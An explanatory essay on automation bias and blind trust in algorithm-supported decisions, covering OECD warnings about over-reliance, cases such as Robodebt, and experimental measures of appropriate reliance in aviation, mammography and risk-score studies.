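# Blind trust in technology and the exercise of human judgement in algorithm-supported decisions

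## Decision support and the OECD's warning about over-reliance

A decision support system is software that gives a score, a warning or a recommendation to a person who formally makes the decision and answers for the result. Benefit offices, courts, hospitals, banks and employers use such systems. Critics suspect that people who see the computer's answer first will often stop looking for their own, and so approve results that nobody has considered. The suspected behaviour has several names, including over-reliance, automation bias (the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own search for and weighing of information) and blind trust (following a system's output without regard to whether it is right in the particular case).

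A prominent warning about over-reliance on decision-support software comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based intergovernmental body established by a convention of December 1960. Its members, mostly wealthy democracies, use it to compare policies and agree on standards. Its recommendations carry political weight but are not legally binding. Judging the OECD's warning first requires knowing what the software does and what part the person plays in the decision.

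### From a claim to a signature

*Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) notes that organisations introduce these systems to improve decisions and to use the data available to them. In an invented example, a woman claims housing benefit by filling in a form with her income, rent and household size. The agency's computer adds data from other offices, such as her tax record and earlier claims. *AI and the future of social protection in OECD countries* (OECD, 2025) reports that member countries increasingly link records in this way.

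The software then turns the file into a number. In older systems, programmers wrote the rules by hand, such as adding ten points if the declared income falls far below the tax record. With machine learning, the program derives its own weights from past cases with known outcomes, such as thousands of claims that inspectors found to be correct or incorrect. For the new file, it produces a probability, say 0.72, that the claim contains an error. That figure reflects how often similar claims turned out to be wrong. It doesn't account for why this woman's income fell in March unless somebody entered the reason in a field that the program reads.

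The agency then sets a cut-off, so that every claim above 0.6 gets the label "high risk, recommend refusal". Where to put the cut-off is a policy choice, because a lower one catches more wrong claims but also throws suspicion on more honest people. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 claims arrive and 50 of them contain an error. The system flags 40 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 correct claims. It has sorted 895 of the 1,000 claims correctly, but of the 135 warnings the official sees, 95, or about 70%, concern people whose claims were in order.

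Finally the official opens the file, sees the label, perhaps reads the payslips or telephones the claimant, and signs the decision, which is legally the official's own. In this example, an official who confirmed every warning would wrongly refuse 95 people. At this stage, those people are protected only if someone looks at the file and is willing to disagree with the label.

Real systems leave this last step to staff in different ways. The Danish Agency for Labour Market and Recruitment uses administrative records and an online survey to predict whether a jobseeker will be out of work for more than 26 weeks. Caseworkers keep full discretion, and the model does not send anyone to a programme. In Barcelona, an algorithm trained on 300,000 interviews proposes services to some 700 staff, who serve around 50,000 clients a year and make the final choice. Korea's workers' compensation service uses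 software to select injured workers for rehabilitation and suggest a plan, and its experts consult the worker before the plan is final. The OECD presents all three as promising but does not report how often staff depart from the system's recommendations, so a reader cannot tell how much of their discretion staff use.

Unlike decision support, an automated decision takes effect without a person considering the individual case. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the standard example. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services compared welfare payments with annual income data from the tax office, averaging the income over the year. Someone who had worked for six months and then claimed benefits for six months could appear to have earned money while on benefits. The department sent out debt notices, and recipients had to prove that they owed nothing. The method gave inaccurate results and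 did not comply with the Social Security Act 1991. As the OECD points out, Robodebt was automated but did not use AI, so people can rely too heavily on a computer's answer even when no AI is involved.

The OECD concludes from Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal that decisions this serious need "meaningful human involvement". The Dutch tax authorities treated foreign-sounding names and dual nationality as signs of fraud, and falsely accused nearly 26,000 families between 2005 and 2019. The OECD faults them for too little human involvement and oversight. That lesson is sound, but critics of decision support are worried about a different problem, which is that an official who is involved and has the file open may still sign without exercising judgement.

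In practice, the two kinds of decision are hard to keep separate. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), lists eligibility assessments for social benefits, medical diagnoses, recruitment and credit approvals among the areas where organisations rely on automated decision-making. A doctor or loan officer may well sign off on the results, but if they follow the recommendation every time, whatever the file contains, the decision is effectively automated.

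### The human in the loop

A "human in the loop" is a person who has to act before a system's output takes effect. The reason for having one, according to *Public policy considerations* (2019), the fourth chapter of the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, is that a person can consider the social context and consequences that the designers did not intend. The OECD reported broad agreement that a score should not be "the sole decision factor" when a decision significantly affects someone's life. A restaurant recommendation, by contrast, does not need a human in the loop.

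The chapter gives the example of a judge who uses AI in criminal sentencing. The judge is a human in the loop, but the OECD did not treat the judge's presence as sufficient. It added that other mechanisms, including the ordinary right of appeal, help ensure that judges treat the AI's recommendation as just one element of the decision. So as early as 2019, the OECD allowed that the person in the loop might also need checking.

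Later OECD papers support the idea less confidently. In *Using Artificial Intelligence in the workplace*, Salvi Del Pero, Wyckoff and Vourch (2022) accept that a human in the loop may help with accountability, but find it unclear which employment decisions require one. In its 2025 paper on social protection, the OECD calls inserting humans into the loop crucial and asks what qualifications or expertise a person needs to question an automated decision, but does not answer. This is a serious gap because an official who lacks the knowledge to question a score can do little except accept it.

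### The warning in the OECD's own words

The OECD gave its fullest warning about overreliance on AI in September 2025, in the first chapter of *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a report on some 200 uses of AI across 11 functions of government. The chapter, *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, groups the risks of government AI into five types: ethical risks, operational risks, exclusion of people without digital access or skills, public resistance, and the risks of inaction. It lists overreliance as an operational risk, alongside cyber threats, systematic errors and hallucinations (invented facts). That classification is debatable, because a claimant whose case no official ever considered has a grievance about how the state treated her, even if an algorithm's score for her case was right.

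The OECD observes that algorithms in government are mostly "tools that inform and influence human decision-making rather than replace it", so its warning is mainly about decision support. It writes that many people see AI systems as neutral and impartial, "leading users to accept results without scrutiny". When government organisations or civil servants "rely too heavily on AI systems", they may miss mistakes and accept incorrect outputs, "diminishing human oversight and judgment". Its example is a health professional who does not cross-check an automated suggestion and so overlooks critical information or makes a wrong diagnosis.

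The OECD gives other reasons for over-reliance besides apparent neutrality. Staff may be unable to see the flaws of an opaque system, which gives them a false sense of trust. They may also fear blame. A civil servant who goes against the system and turns out to be wrong "will seem doubly responsible", and some government systems require officials to justify in writing any departure from the advice. An official in that position might follow a recommendation while thinking poorly of it, so "trust" does not describe this behaviour well.

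The phrase "too heavily" implies that there is a right amount of reliance, but the OECD does not explain how an agency would find it. Much of the passage also summarises other people's research and describes what can or might happen. The OECD can cite studies of AI-assisted decisions for the tendency to give algorithmic recommendations too much weight, but it relies on what "some experts assert" for the gravest consequences, such as an erosion of empathy and a neglect of human suffering.

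The OECD also does not want governments to avoid AI. At the launch of the report, its director for public governance, Elsa Pilichowski, called over-reliance a key risk for public trust and recalled cases in which authorities had wrongly accused people of fraud or unpaid debts. She also warned that governments that adopt AI too slowly will lose trust by keeping services that are unfit for purpose, according to the Global Government Forum's *OECD urges governments to take ‘high-benefit, low-risk’ approach to AI* (2025).

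### "Blind faith" and "blind trust"

The OECD uses its strongest language when it writes that, according to some experts, the habit of overreliance is creating "blind faith" in technology. It keeps "blind faith" in quotation marks and cites two works from 2023 for the phrase, so it passes on the view without quite adopting it. Its other discussions of the subject use milder language, such as "sole decision factor" in the 2019 book and references to human involvement in the social protection paper. Salvi Del Pero and colleagues, in a working paper that gives their own views and not the OECD's, write that systematic reliance on AI-informed decisions can reduce workers' autonomy and agency.

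None of these passages contains the phrase "blind trust". *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a British guide for the public sector, does use it, defining automation bias as "an attitude of blind trust in automation". A UK government department funded the research, but the guide carries a notice that its findings do not represent government policy. A writer who attributes a warning about "blind trust" to the OECD or the British government is therefore probably paraphrasing. The phrase is ordinary English, and neither body can claim to have coined it.

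Zerilli and colleagues also give a longer and better definition. An operator with automation bias defers to a system's outputs so much that they overlook or ignore evidence that the system is failing. An observer can check whether there was evidence of failure and whether the operator acted on it. An attitude is harder to see and may not predict what people do. The literature that the three researchers reviewed includes officials who had misgivings about an algorithm but used it anyway, and officials who trusted one but did not use it.

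Their review also narrowed 514 records on AI in government to 35 systematic reviews and found, to their surprise, that little of this literature dealt with automation bias. That should temper the warnings, since the idea comes from decades of research on how people work with machines more generally. Zerilli and colleagues nonetheless argue that an official who relies uncritically on an algorithm probably breaches administrative law.

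### What the OECD AI Principles require

The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out the OECD's formal position and contains the OECD AI Principles. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD Council updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the text more broadly on 3 May 2024. The definition covers software that generates either recommendations or decisions, so it includes decision-support software that counts as AI.

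Under the 2024 wording of Principle 1.2(b), "AI actors", who include the organisations that deploy a system, should put in place safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". These should also address misuse and uses outside the intended purpose, in a manner appropriate to the context. The 2019 text referred to a capacity for "human determination", a phrase the OECD's own social protection paper still quoted in June 2025. The new wording is weaker in one respect, because "determination" at least suggested that a human settles the matter, whereas a person can oversee a process without deciding anything in it.

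The revised Principle 1.4(b) adds that, where appropriate, people should have mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Under Principle 1.3, people adversely affected by an output should have information that allows them to challenge it.

These provisions all concern what people are able to do. A benefits agency that gave its officials an override button and a day of training, and told claimants how to appeal, could fairly argue that it had followed the OECD on these points, even if its officials never used the button.

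### A weak claim and a strong claim

The warnings combine two claims that need different evidence. The weaker claim is that people check less when a system advises them, and the stronger is that they stop judging at all. Judging here means considering the case oneself and being truly open to departing from the advice.

The file in the housing claim might hold payslips, a tenancy agreement and an employer's letter explaining the drop in income. Without the software, the official would have read all three. If the weak claim is true, she reads the payslips, finds that they fit the software's warning, and leaves the letter unopened. She has still used her judgement, though on less information, and a payslip that contradicted the warning would have stopped her from accepting it. If the strong claim is true, no document could have stopped her, because she made up her mind when she saw the warning.

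A high rate of agreement between officials and software does not establish either claim. An official who confirms 95 recommendations out of 100 may have considered all 100 and found 95 sound. Cases in which the recommendation is wrong and the evidence against it is easy to see are more informative, but even then an official who was open to persuasion may have missed the error by reading too quickly.

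The OECD makes both a weak and a strong claim without distinguishing them. The weak claim is that judgement is "diminishing", while accepting results "without scrutiny" comes close to the strong one. The OECD draws on studies of AI-assisted decisions, which show that people tend to give algorithmic recommendations too much weight. This supports only the weak claim, because a person who gives advice too much weight is still weighing it against something.

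## Blind trust and justified reliance

An official who nearly always agrees with the software may still have judged every case herself, so heavy reliance is not necessarily blind trust. On the simple definition, she trusts blindly only if she follows an output without regard to whether it is right in that case. The test is therefore whether anything in the file could have changed her decision, and she can fail it even when the software's label happened to be correct.

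### Misuse, disuse and algorithm aversion

Researchers described over-reliance in cockpits and factories long before AI reached benefit offices. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. The term implies no bad intent here, unlike in much writing on AI policy. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator whatever work remains. By this definition, an agency that gives an official 200 scored files a day to confirm may be abusing automation even before the official over-relies on the scores.

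False alarms are a common cause of disuse. They often occur because designers forget that the problem they want to detect is rare. At the invented housing agency, 95 of the 135 warnings concern people whose claims are in order. After telephoning a few dozen of these people, an official may start to ignore the warnings, including the 40 that are right.

People also reject advice because they consider a machine's judgement inferior, which is called algorithm aversion. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) mentions paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Aversion is the opposite of blind trust, but an official who dismisses every warning pays as little attention to the file as one who confirms them all. A remedy for one fault can also worsen the other. *Does More Advice Help?*, a 2024 paper on second opinions, notes that "cognitive forcing",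 design that makes people think before they accept advice, reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

Over-reliance produces errors of commission and errors of omission. An official commits an error of commission when she follows wrong advice, such as by refusing one of the 95 correct claims that the software flagged. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The housing software does not flag 10 of the 50 faulty claims, and an official who reads only flagged files will pay all 10. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

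Omissions are harder for an agency to discover. People may appeal when the agency wrongly refuses their claims, but they have little reason to complain when it wrongly pays them. A review of only the flagged cases will therefore miss part of the damage.

### Trust matched to reliability

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, and trust influences it, but so do workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own ability. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, and a civil servant who fears blame may follow a score she distrusts.

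Questionnaires about trust are weak evidence of blind trust. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how much they agreed with its advice. Lee and See cite the more surprising finding that people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the comparison group detected 18.7%.

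Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trusting the system more than that is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trusting it less is distrust, which may lead to disuse. Lee and See also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. It is poor if someone trusts a program that is right 70% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function of the system and changes with circumstances.

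Specificity matters most for blind trust. Imagine that the housing software is right in 90% of all claims but in only 60% of claims from self-employed people, whose income varies from month to month. An official who believes that it is right 90% of the time is correct about the system as a whole, but she will trust it too much whenever a self-employed person applies. Telling staff the system's overall accuracy, which is probably the easiest step for an agency, would not correct this.

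### Why an agreement rate cannot reveal blind trust

Suppose a system makes the right recommendation in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Officials A and B each reject its recommendation 50 times, and official C never does. Because each case has only two possible answers, an official who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the right answer.

| Official | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Agreement with the system | Correct decisions |
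|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | 95% | 940 |
| B | 5 | 45 | 95% | 860 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100% | 900 |

A and B have the same agreement rate, but A gets 80 more cases right. One recommendation in ten is wrong, so any 50 chosen at random will include 5 wrong ones on average. B could therefore expect the same score by rejecting every twentieth recommendation without opening a file. B's departures look like independence in the agency's statistics but show no ability to tell good advice from bad. C follows every recommendation and gets more cases right than B. If an agency required staff to make a minimum number of departures, C could just as easily start to reject recommendations as B does as to reject them as A does.

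The same objection applies to recorded override rates, which measure how often people reject the advice instead of how often they accept it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. They point out that neither figure shows whether the reliance was appropriate, because neither accounts for whether the advice was correct.

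B's record also shows that the usual terms, over-reliance and under-reliance, can give contradictory descriptions of the same person. B does worse than the system alone, which suggests under-reliance, yet 95 of B's 140 errors came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues found this contradiction in published experiments in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). They resolve it by separating how often a person follows the system from how well the person can tell when to follow it.

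A simplified version of their calculation can be applied to A and B. An official who departs from the advice exactly 50 times can get at most 950 cases right. A falls 10 short of that and B falls 90 short, and these shortfalls measure how poorly each distinguished wrong advice from right advice. If the files contained enough to expose all 100 errors, both officials got a further 50 cases wrong because they departed from the advice too rarely. Guo and colleagues count only the cases in which the person's own view differed from the system's, so a full calculation would require knowing what A and B thought before they saw the advice.

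### Measuring appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, build their measures on that first opinion. A person judges the case alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final judgement. Where the advice merely confirms the first judgement, nobody can say whether the person relied on the system or on themselves, so Schemmer and colleagues leave those cases out. From the rest they calculate two ratios:

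- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the number of wrong first judgements that the person corrected after right advice, divided by all wrong first judgements that met right advice.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the number of right first judgements that the person kept against wrong advice, divided by all right first judgements that met wrong advice.

Suppose an official judges 100 housing claims before seeing the software's answers. She is right in 70 and the software in 80. In 60 claims both are right and in 10 both are wrong, so these 70 don't affect either measure. In 20 claims she is wrong and the software is right, and she changes her mind in 12 of them, which gives a RAIR of 12/20, or 60%. In the remaining 10 claims she is right and the software is wrong. She keeps her answer in 7, so her RSR is 7/10, or 70%. She finishes with 60 + 12 + 7 = 79 correct decisions.

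A colleague starts with the same judgements and sees the same advice. Among the claims where he initially disagrees with the software, he switches to its answer in only 5 of the 20 where it is right and in all 10 where it is wrong. His RAIR is 25% and his RSR is zero. Both officials end up agreeing with the software in 85 claims out of 100, but the colleague gets only 65 right, five fewer than before he saw any advice.

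Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for people who perform better with advice than either they or the system do alone. The first official misses this standard because she decided 79 claims correctly and the software decided 80. She would have met it if she had corrected two more of her errors. Because a difference of two claims can change the result, an agency would learn more from the ratios.

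The ratios also have to be read together, because someone who ignores all advice has a perfect RSR and a RAIR of zero, while someone who follows all advice has the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the AI's advice was wrong by design. Participants who saw advice without explanations had an RSR of about 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But their RAIR was about 30%, so they also kept their first answer in about 70% of the cases where it was wrong and the advice was right. They kept right and wrong answers at almost the same rate, which suggests that the high RSR reflects a general tendency to keep their first answer more than an ability to recognise wrong advice. People do only slightly better than chance at this task,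 so participants had little basis for judging the advice.

A second group saw the same advice with the most influential words highlighted. Their RAIR rose to about 39%, while their RSR, at about 69%, did not change significantly. This hints that highlighting helped them tell right advice from wrong, but other experiments are less encouraging. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR, as expected if people simply followed the advice more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but participants did not become measurably better at telling right advice from wrong. People can raise their score just by following a system more often if it is usually right.

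To calculate these ratios for its own staff, an agency would need four items for each case: the official's first judgement, the advice, the final decision and the correct answer. If the label appears as soon as the official opens the file, the official makes no judgement before seeing it. Asking for a first judgement also changes how officials work. Schemmer and colleagues note that people who commit to an answer before seeing the advice may over-rely on it less, or may cling to their first answer, so the measurement only approximates normal behaviour.

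The correct answer is often harder to get. An inspector can establish whether a housing claim contained an error, but usually only if somebody investigates the claim. When the Danish employment agency predicts that a jobseeker will be out of work for more than 26 weeks, nobody can know that day whether it is right, and the help the jobseeker then receives may change the outcome. Some choices have no single correct answer, a difficulty that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) raises about personal and moral advice. A person can still defer blindly when making such choices, but researchers cannot calculate either ratio.

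### A pilot, a doctor and an official

A pilot hears a collision warning that orders a climb, has seconds to respond, and climbs without looking for the other aircraft. This seems to fit the simple definition of blind trust, because the pilot has not considered whether the warning is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the term in much the same way, arguing that someone who receives an answer they cannot check must either trust it blindly or disregard it.

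But Fok and Weld also give the reason for treating the pilot differently. They call reliance "outcome-graded" if it counts as appropriate only when the advice turns out to be right. A bank might receive two identical loan applications, with the same advice to lend, and see one borrower repay and the other default. By this standard, the loan officer relied on the advice appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, which is appropriate when the person has reason to expect the system to do better than they would.

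The pilot's climb passes that test if trials have shown that the warnings are more reliable than a pilot's own view in the time available, even if the pilot hasn't seen the trials. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they don't know because of the education and regulation behind the role, and a pilot can rely on training and certification in a similar way. Whoever tested the system and made the rule had already considered whether the warnings were right.

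Blind trust should therefore be defined as following an output with neither attention to the case nor good grounds for expecting the system to be right in cases of that kind. A pilot who would climb even when a warning light shows that a sensor has failed trusts blindly, because the grounds for the rule no longer hold. An official who has only a supplier's brochure to go on lacks such grounds from the start. An official with sound test results does not trust blindly when she follows a score without examining the case, but she may still fail to exercise the judgement her office demands. Whether she would be wrong to defer to a system that predicts better than she does is a separate question.

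The doctor uses software that scores scans from 0 to 1 for signs of disease. She reads a scan herself only when its score lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and otherwise accepts the software's answer. Her policy may be careful, although it looks like blind trust in every clear score. If the software gets 40 of 200 borderline scans wrong but only 8 of 800 clear ones, reading a fifth of the scans gives her a chance to catch five-sixths of the errors. Her trust has what Lee and See call specificity, because it varies with the kind of case.

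Her policy depends on the software giving middle-range scores to the scans it is likely to get wrong. If a new scanner produces images unlike those in the training data, the software may give some of them very high or very low scores that are badly wrong, and she will never open those scans. The low scores are especially worrying because accepting one could mean missing a disease, an error of omission. She has good grounds for her policy if she or a colleague regularly reads a random sample of the scans scored outside the middle range and finds few errors. If nobody has checked such scans since the hospital installed the software, she is trusting it blindly on them.

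The official reads every file from beginning to end and has never departed from the score. She appears conscientious, but her reading does not show that she exercises her own judgement. She may be looking for support for a conclusion she has already accepted, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion reduced people's scrutiny of its reasoning. She may equally have weighed each file and found the score convincing every time.

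If her record matches official C's, she followed 100 wrong recommendations, and the contents of those 100 files matter more than those of the other 900. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person may be able to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. If all 100 errors were random and the files gave no hint of them, even the most careful reader in the office would have followed the same advice, so her perfect agreement is no evidence against her. If 60 of the files held a letter or payslip that plainly contradicted the score, and she read each one and still confirmed the score, her reading did not influence her decisions.

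Many files fall between these extremes because they can be checked, but only slowly. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they make advice easier to verify. In their survey of 29 experimental results, they found only five in which explanations clearly helped people and AI together outperform either alone. In all five, the explanation let people check the answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes the general rule, arguing that an explanation can be useful without directly revealing the right answer. On either view, an official can be expected to have acted on the evidence only if she could have found and understood it in the time she had. An employer's letter on page 2 of a housing file meets that condition more easily than an inconsistency spread over four years of tax records.

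## Why people stop checking automated advice

An official who ignores the employer's letter on page 2 of a housing file may not have read it, or she may have read it and given it too little weight. Psychologists explain such lapses in several ways. Checking takes effort, people may shift their own estimates towards a number they see on the screen, and their attention may flag when a system is usually right. They may also think machines are more objective than they are themselves, or fear being blamed if they overrule a system that turns out to be right. Experiments support some of these explanations much better than others, and most of the experiments show that people check less, not that they stop using their own judgement.

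### Saved effort

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research of the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots on simulated flights in computerised cockpits. They described automation bias as a shortcut in which people rely on an automated cue instead of searching vigilantly for information.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people with and without an automated aid. According to Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on the map, they had to press the right button. These events occurred 100 times over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

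Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid stayed silent at six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The table shows the average number of correct responses.

| What the aid did | Students with the aid | Students without it |
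|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt (6 events) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

In one experiment, some students worked with an automated aid and others worked without one. When the aid gave no alert, students who had it missed 41% of events, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though a correct gauge or map was on the same screen.

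Over all 100 events the aid helped, because it was right so often. Unaided participants did better only on the events where the aid failed, though the abstract of the 1999 article states the result without this qualification. At the rates in the table, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed at about 20 events in 100, assuming the students using it did not start to check more as the failures mounted.

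These results clearly show that people checked less, but it is harder to say whether anyone stopped judging. Of the 39 students whose responses Skitka reports, nine followed all six wrong instructions and one followed none. The other 29 resisted at least one, so something on the screen could still change what they did. The nine are the most likely cases of blind trust, but six events are too few to establish that no gauge reading would ever have stopped them.

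Skitka then asked whether people who follow wrong instructions don't look at contrary evidence or look at it and discount it. She gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student decided 18 times which engine to shut down, while Skitka varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport.

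Students showed no overall preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference. The 69 students given a scenario about a car's warning system also showed no overall preference. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably not looked at the gauges before they acted.

The best evidence for the effort explanation is that the bias disappeared when the scenario printed the gauge readings next to the computer's advice, so the students did not have to look for them. But the scenario also removed the joystick and the time pressure, and it turned a quick response into a deliberate comparison of percentages. Any of these changes might have contributed to the result. The simulator students also did not feel that the aid saved them work. They rated the task just as difficult as the unaided students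 did, reported the same effort, and tracked the target no better.

Professional pilots have made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, yet in a questionnaire afterwards they said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They knew the right procedure but did not follow it, so teaching it again would probably have achieved little.

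### Attention when errors are rare

A common explanation for poor monitoring is that people stop looking for errors they rarely find. The simulator experiment does not isolate this cause because it compared people who had an aid with people who had none, and the aid failed equally often for everyone who had it. A direct test would give similar groups aids that fail at different rates.

The students' estimates of the aid's reliability complicate this explanation. Those who used the aid guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, yet they still left much of the monitoring to it. Students who thought it gave wrong instructions more often did tend to make fewer omission errors (correlation -0.35) and fewer commission errors (correlation -0.44). This may be because people check more when they expect mistakes, or because students who check the gauges notice more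 wrong instructions.

Eye-tracking gives a more direct view of attention. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used it to study ten experienced readers from the British breast screening programme, who examined 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers found a median of 71% of those cancers without AI and 39% with it.

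Their eye movements changed much less. On those 14 cases, the readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it, a fall of about 6%. The drop would have been far larger if they had simply stopped looking. Some readers may have seen the suspicious area and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. Skitka did not find this kind of discounting among her students.

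The average time spent on a whole image can also hide a change in where people look. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports an experiment by Jessie Gommers and colleagues in which radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Hall (2025), who appears to describe the same experiment, reports that 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms and took no less time with AI. This is a sensible use of attention if the AI flags the right places, but any cancer it misses is in the part of the image that now gets less time.

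The British readers did not accept every mark the AI made. With its help, they correctly cleared 39% of the 14 healthy cases it had wrongly flagged, compared with 21% when they worked alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy case that the AI had marked with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it unaided, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them, even though the software displayed them as warnings.

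The experiment was small, and every reader used the AI in the second round, so Taib and colleagues could not fully separate the AI's effect from that of rereading the cases. The AI was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases. That many errors made them easier to study, but in ordinary screening most women are healthy, and an AI system that erred so often would not stay in use. If people do become less watchful when errors are rare, the experiment may understate the problem.

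### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Experience might protect people against bad advice, because experts have more knowledge to check it against. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested this with 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images, after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

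| Experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the software's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, but they still got over half of those mammograms wrong. An agency that assessed its staff only on cases where the software was right would therefore have little evidence of who could catch its errors.

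Some of the drop may be due to harder images rather than automation bias. The two sets of ratings are for different mammograms, and some of the 12 may have been hard to rate even without a suggestion. Separating the two effects would require unaided ratings of the same images.

The radiologists were still using their own judgement, since they did not always copy the suggestion. Even the inexperienced group gave the correct rating about one time in five after a wrong suggestion, and all three groups gave a wrong rating about one time in five after a correct one.

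### Anchoring on a number

In anchoring, a person makes an estimate by starting from a number and adjusting too little. This can happen even when the number is plainly irrelevant. In 2006 Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had judges throw a pair of loaded dice before they proposed a sentence for shoplifting. Judges who rolled a high number proposed eight months on average, compared with five months for those who rolled a low number.

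Vaccaro and Waldo tested whether risk scores have a similar effect. They used COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In their first experiment, 225 people recruited online read short profiles of 40 real defendants and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. The group that saw only the profiles was right in 54.2% of cases, the group that also saw the COMPAS scores in 51.0%, and the group that saw the scores with a warning about possible racial bias in 53.5%. These differences were not statistically significant. COMPAS was right in 65% of cases.

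In their second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo found that the scores considerably influenced participants' judgements, though they had earlier seemed to have no effect. One group saw scores that were up to three points too low, and another saw scores for the same defendants that were up to three points too high. On average, the first group rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 out of 10 and the second group at 5.96.

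The first experiment measured accuracy, so it could miss this effect. If a score moves some people towards the right answer and others away from it, their average accuracy may hardly change. An agency therefore cannot conclude that its officials are ignoring a system just because they are as accurate as they were before the agency bought it.

But the second experiment does not establish anchoring in the strict sense. Unlike a dice roll, a risk score is supposed to contain information about the defendant, so someone who raises an estimate after seeing a high score may be weighing the score as evidence. Participants also did not simply copy the score, since scores that differed by up to six points moved their average rating by about two.

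Changing when people see the advice is a better test. If people anchor on the first number they see, those who see the advice at the start should end up closer to it than those who make their own estimate first. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, tried this with 531 people, who estimated how likely offenders were to be rearrested. They found no anchoring. Participants who had committed to an estimate before seeing the software's figure ended up closer to it than those who saw it from the start.

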